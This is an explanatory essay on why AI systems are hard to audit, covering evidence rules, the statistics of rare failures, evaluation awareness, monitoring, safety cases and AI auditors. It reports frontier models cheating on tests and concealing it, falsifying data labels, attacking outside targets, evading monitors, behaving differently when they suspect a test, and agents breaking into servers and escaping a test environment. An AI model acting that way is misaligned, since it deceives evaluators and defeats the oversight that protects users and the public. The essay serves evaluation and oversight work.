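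Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. Judges should also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has access to it. Lawyers could use these questions just as well to cross-examine the developer's statistician.

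The committee wanted technology experts to examine the draft rule at its autumn meeting, but the rule's prospects have not improved. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI evidence project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

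The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested another way to close the gap, using the hearsay rule. That rule generally bars witnesses from repeating another person's statement to prove that it is true. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, with exceptions for the more trustworthy kinds. The committee had thought the rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

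Under Bellin's proposal, the patient could not use the assistant's printout to prove that the doctor missed a heart attack unless an exception applied. Under current rules, the doctor's lawyers would have to ask the judge to exclude the printout on more general grounds, such as that it is much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. The patient would do better to call a cardiologist who had read the records and could answer questions about them.

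## Can anyone vouch for the most capable systems?

The maker's statistician sampled 300,000 conversations because a much smaller sample could not have supported the advertised harm rate, even if it contained no harmful advice. The short calculation behind that number also shows why testing cannot establish claims about extremely rare failures, such as a frontier model causing a catastrophe.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

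Suppose the assistant gives seriously harmful advice in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that one conversation is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no harm cannot conclude that p is zero, but can rule out any value of p that would have produced such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of:

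(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 conversations. Supporting a rate of 1 in a billion requires about 3 billion, which would take the assistant 3,000 years at a million conversations a year.

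A good product can easily fail such a test. If the true rate of harmful conversations were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would have only a 22 percent chance of containing none. Allowing one harmful conversation would raise the required sample to about 474,000. So the maker needs either a product far better than its claim or a much larger sample.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied similar reasoning to software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. They considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. Testing would still take too long if they fixed faults as they appeared. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli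 estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for a system that rarely receives inputs in actual use but that testers can run very fast. A chatbot partly fits this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But they also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a physician needs three minutes per conversation, reading 300,000 conversations takes about seven and a half years of full-time work, and reading 3 billion takes 75,000 years.

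Other specialists broadly agree about the limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

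### Four assumptions behind the number

The 3/n rule holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, the trials are independent, the judge is reliable and the system stays the same.

Suppose that one real conversation in 1,000 concerns a newborn, and the assistant gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 50 such conversations. These conversations alone would produce 2 harmful ones per 100,000 overall, twice the advertised limit. A test with no conversations about newborns would miss all of them, however large it was. Deliberate misuse is even harder to sample, because an attacker who finds a request that works will keep using it.

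Trials stop being independent when testers reuse their material. A tester could write 3,000 patient stories and word each one in 100 ways to get 300,000 conversations. If the assistant handles every wording of a story the same way, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials and supports a rate of 1 in 1,000.

If a grader catches only a fraction s of harmful answers, the bound weakens to 3/(s × n). With the faulty grader, which catches one in ten, 300,000 apparently clean conversations support an upper bound of only 1 in 10,000. A model can also make the grader's work harder by hiding what it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that during METR's evaluation the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal it.

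Finally, conversations with version 4.1 count only towards a claim about version 4.1. At a million conversations a year, collecting 300,000 takes about 16 weeks. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and released the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, ten weeks later. A maker that replaced its assistant's model every ten weeks would never collect 300,000 conversations with any one version.

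### Models that recognise a test

A model can break the first assumption by itself if it notices that a conversation is a test and behaves differently. Researchers call noticing the test "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six models, using a simple classifier to separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on the models' internal activity. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

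An internal distinction does not have to affect behaviour, but other experiments suggest that it can. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

Recognizing a test may have a small average effect on a model's behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared runs in which a model had written that it was in a safety test with runs in which researchers had removed that sentence. Keeping the sentence raised refusals by about 3.9 percentage points. When the sentence described a test of ability instead, the change was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures come only from runs in which the model did not mention testing again, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

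A shift of four percentage points hardly matters to a claim that a model usually refuses dangerous requests, but it matters a great deal to a claim about rare events, because it is 4,000 times as large as a rate of 1 in 100,000. The effect also varies with the model and the kind of test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

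Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of one task, in which the model labeled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, that supports a rate below about 1 in 6,700 for that prompt.

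Astra's written reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. Given this awareness and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

An evaluator cannot fix this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because models may notice tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises an analysis of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis found that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic later reported that test awareness in the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5,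 was significant and "not always verbalized".

Anthropic had already withheld one set of results for this reason. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised that extreme scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime were tests. The tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them in runs where it did not say so.

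A model can look worse, as well as better, when it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be weaker evidence of real danger. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

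Models also misjudge what a test is for. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, the model tried to game one of the tests but was completely wrong about its purpose in roughly 70 percent of samples, according to Forkast. Such mistakes don't make the results much more reliable, since a model acting on a wrong guess still isn't behaving as it would in ordinary use.

Suppose the medical assistant recognises 40 percent of test conversations as tests and gives perfect advice in those. A clean test of 300,000 conversations then contains only 180,000 informative ones and supports a rate of 1 in 60,000. An auditor could correct for that if they knew the 40 percent figure, but nobody can measure it reliably.

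More realistic tests help. OpenAI had Astra produce the next step in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. An AI judge asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, when random guessing would give 50 percent. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's steps as severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned a test.

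That is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, but weaker evidence about the worst behaviour. The monitor put none of Astra's steps in its highest category, but even if it missed nothing, 54,218 clean tasks are only enough to suggest that such behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

The medical assistant's auditor can avoid most of the problem by using conversations with real patients, but an auditor checking whether a model would help cause a catastrophe cannot wait for real cases.

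### Ten weeks between models and three days to test one

Frontier developers released models in 2026 faster than outsiders could examine them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, then released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 after that. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls system cards of more than 200 pages normal and mainly covers what has changed since the last one. Another commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that version 6.1 already existed while outsiders were still assessing the evidence on Astra.

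Even a developer's own account of its system may take longer to become final than customers expect. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, which had been wrong because of a misconfiguration. A hospital that chose the model in the first week would have relied on the original, incorrect scores.

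Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo still completed at least 30,000 runs of one task, so the short deadline probably limited the time to design new tests and study surprising results more than it limited the number of trials.

Skilled people are also scarce. Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told the magazine that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also thinks access to a million documents is as useless as access to none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. Such an audit takes up the time of the developer's experts as well as the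 auditor's.

There is no good count of qualified evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. But the signatories included researchers who don't audit anyone, and some evaluators presumably didn't sign.

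California may soon have better information about evaluators, because Governor Newsom signed a law in September creating a registry of them. He also signed SB 813, after an earlier attempt to pass it failed. The state must now certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. If OpenAI kept releasing a major model every ten weeks, it would release about six more before then.

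Having more evaluators would not necessarily make them more candid. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, told CalMatters that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in".

Models that a company uses only internally can go without any outside review. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, for example if someone steals it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company began requiring alignment tests before its staff could use Astra widely, but it ran the tests itself.

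For risks from misaligned models, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at release. Company-wide assessments can cover internal models and do not depend on a launch date, but they still need the company's consent, as METR's pilot did.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators to find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends.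 Evaluators who visit for three days stay independent but learn much less. Rotating embedded evaluators between companies could reduce the risk of capture, but it would require more evaluators, who are already scarce.

### Opinions that expire

If a system keeps changing, an auditor can limit their opinion to the conditions they examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would occasionally review slow-changing matters in depth, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and would do so again after a new release or serious incident.

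For the medical assistant, the opinion might lapse when the maker changes the model, filters or instructions, or when more than 10 percent of conversations are about children. The maker's software could report the first kind of change automatically. This would stop a salesperson from using an opinion on version 4.1 to sell version 4.2.

An opinion can also become doubtful without any change to the system. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. An opinion that relied on the earlier rating should lapse too, but no automatic check of software versions would have triggered the lapse.

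Expiry mainly protects the auditor, who no longer answers for what happens afterwards, while the hospital is still using the assistant with its patients. If a new version arrives every 10 weeks and a proper test takes 16 weeks, the hospital would have no valid opinion most of the time. It would have to keep the old version running or accept a weaker opinion on the new one, perhaps based on a smaller test of the parts most likely to have changed.

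### Monitoring a system in use

Monitoring collects evidence from real use, so it depends less on whether a test looks real. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, as it already did internally. The internal system alerts staff, who can stop a task. The maker of a medical AI assistant could similarly have a grader read every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a physician. At a million conversations a year, the grader would have read 300,000 within 16 weeks of release.

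The hospital would be using the assistant before anyone had enough evidence to vouch for it. That may be acceptable if the risk is occasional bad advice that nurses can catch. When the risk is a catastrophe, people can't safely learn from failures in use, because the first failure may be the one the opinion was meant to rule out.

Specialists disagree about how much auditors should rely on real use of a model. Chiodo argues that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not let auditors anticipate new problems. In August, Transluce reported that models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. Steinhardt said older models sometimes revealed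 in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

The same difficulty applies to monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra writes less of it. The company also found that Astra was better at avoiding detection when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests showed better behaviour overall, but said it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. An outside auditor could confirm that the monitor was running, but would need separate evidence of how much it misses.

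### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a developer might argue that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon because the model refuses such requests, a filter blocks any the model would otherwise answer, and a monitor alerts staff to anything the filter misses.

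This helps an auditor because each part needs a different kind of evidence, and a reviewer can accept some parts while rejecting others. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage but found several supporting claims weak.

The danger lies in how the parts combine. Suppose testers send 3,000 dangerous requests to each of the three safeguards separately and none gets through. By the 3/n rule, each safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in a billion, so 9,000 trials appear to establish what would otherwise take 3 billion.

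Multiplying the three safeguards' failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that 1 dangerous request in 10,000 uses an unusual scientific vocabulary that all three fail to recognise. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate claimed in the safety case. A sample of 3,000 dangerous requests would have about a 74 percent chance of including no such request.

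Butler and Finelli made the same objection to a popular way of making software reliable, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the computer uses the answer most versions give. They cited an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards may be even more alike, because one company often builds all of them, sometimes from related models.

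A safety case can still be convincing if its parts have different weaknesses. For example, a rule that keeps the model off a laboratory's ordering system can work even if another safeguard fails to recognise scientific vocabulary. The auditor may help most by looking for a single cause that would defeat several safeguards at once, and by refusing to multiply their failure rates together until the developer has explained why no such cause is likely.

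### AI systems that do the auditing

AI systems already do much of the evaluation work. OpenAI used models to judge whether Astra had misbehaved, and the UK institute used models to simulate the systems that Astra attacked. Anthropic relied on an automated assessment when it stated that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour. AI could relieve the shortage of evaluators, since a model can read 300,000 conversations far faster than physicians can. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise records too sensitive for the auditors to see.

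The 3/n rule gives a practical way to check such a grader. If physicians collect 300 answers that they agree are seriously harmful and the grader catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. But the 300 answers have to resemble the harmful answers the assistant actually gives, and a set collected for version 4.1 may not represent the mistakes of version 4.2.

An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the model it audits. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have had good reasons, since the most capable models are best at investigating and only a few companies make them. But if both models had been trained to treat the same shortcut as harmless, neither would report it. Using models from two unrelated developers would help, as long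 as the auditing organization tested whether they make different mistakes.

An AI auditor cannot pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Existing law suggests that this is the firm that signs the audit opinion. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's statement, and engineering boards hold engineers responsible for sealed work that AI helped produce. Under the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation, the firm could defend itself by showing that it had checked the AI auditor carefully.

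The firm would probably recover little from the company that supplied the AI auditor. Suppliers' terms commonly cap liability at one year's fees, which may be close to nothing if the supplier provides the computing credits free. If the supplier is also the company under audit, a mistake by its model could result in a favourable opinion for the supplier and leave the firm to pay for the error.

Many audit firms might also use the same AI model. A fault in that model could make hundreds of audit opinions wrong at once, whereas a human auditor's bad habit affects only that auditor's clients. An insurer that covered several of those firms would face all their claims together.

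### Claims that stay checkable as models improve

Another response is to audit the company's past actions instead of the model's future behavior. An auditor can use a developer's records to check whether it ran a stated test, however capable the model is. For Astra's HealthBench scores, an auditor could have compared the test settings with the published description and perhaps caught the misconfiguration before release.

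Other claims become harder to check as models improve, because the tests become easier to recognise and the work becomes harder to judge:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | Does a more capable model make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran all six tests in our framework on the released version." | Compare the test records and the version with the framework | Hardly |
| "The monitor covered every session in October." | Compare the monitor's logs with usage records | Hardly, though there may be more sessions |
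| "The model scored 62 percent on this test." | Repeat the test | Somewhat, because the model may recognise the test or cheat |
| "Severe misbehaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 real tasks." | Judge at least 30,000 tasks drawn from real use | Yes, because the judge has to understand more difficult work |
| "The model will never cause a catastrophe." | No amount of testing is enough | Yes, because there are more ways it could happen |

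A company can make the first two claims truthfully and still release a dangerous model if its tests were badly designed or its monitor misses most misbehaviour. Checking these claims is still worthwhile because it exposes careless or dishonest developers, and because the other claims rely on the same records.

Testing is also better at refuting the last claim than at supporting it. One verified case of a model attempting something catastrophic would refute it, but a million clean runs would not establish how the model would behave in a new situation or how its next version would behave. An auditor who has found nothing can honestly describe the search, including the number of trials, how often the model mentioned being tested, and what nobody tried.

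Butler and Finelli saw two options for life-critical software: accept a level of reliability that tests could demonstrate, or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. They wrote that "neither option is very appealing". Developers of AI systems can sometimes make the first option more acceptable by limiting the harm a failure could do. A medical assistant that can only send messages to a nurse needs a much less demanding safety claim than one that can prescribe drugs.

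For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to restrict its access to networks, money and laboratory equipment. An auditor can inspect such barriers and hire people to attack them, which is easier than predicting everything the model might do. But the barriers must also withstand the model's own attempts to get past them. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July, so the auditor would have to retest the barriers with each more capable model before the company gave it real work.
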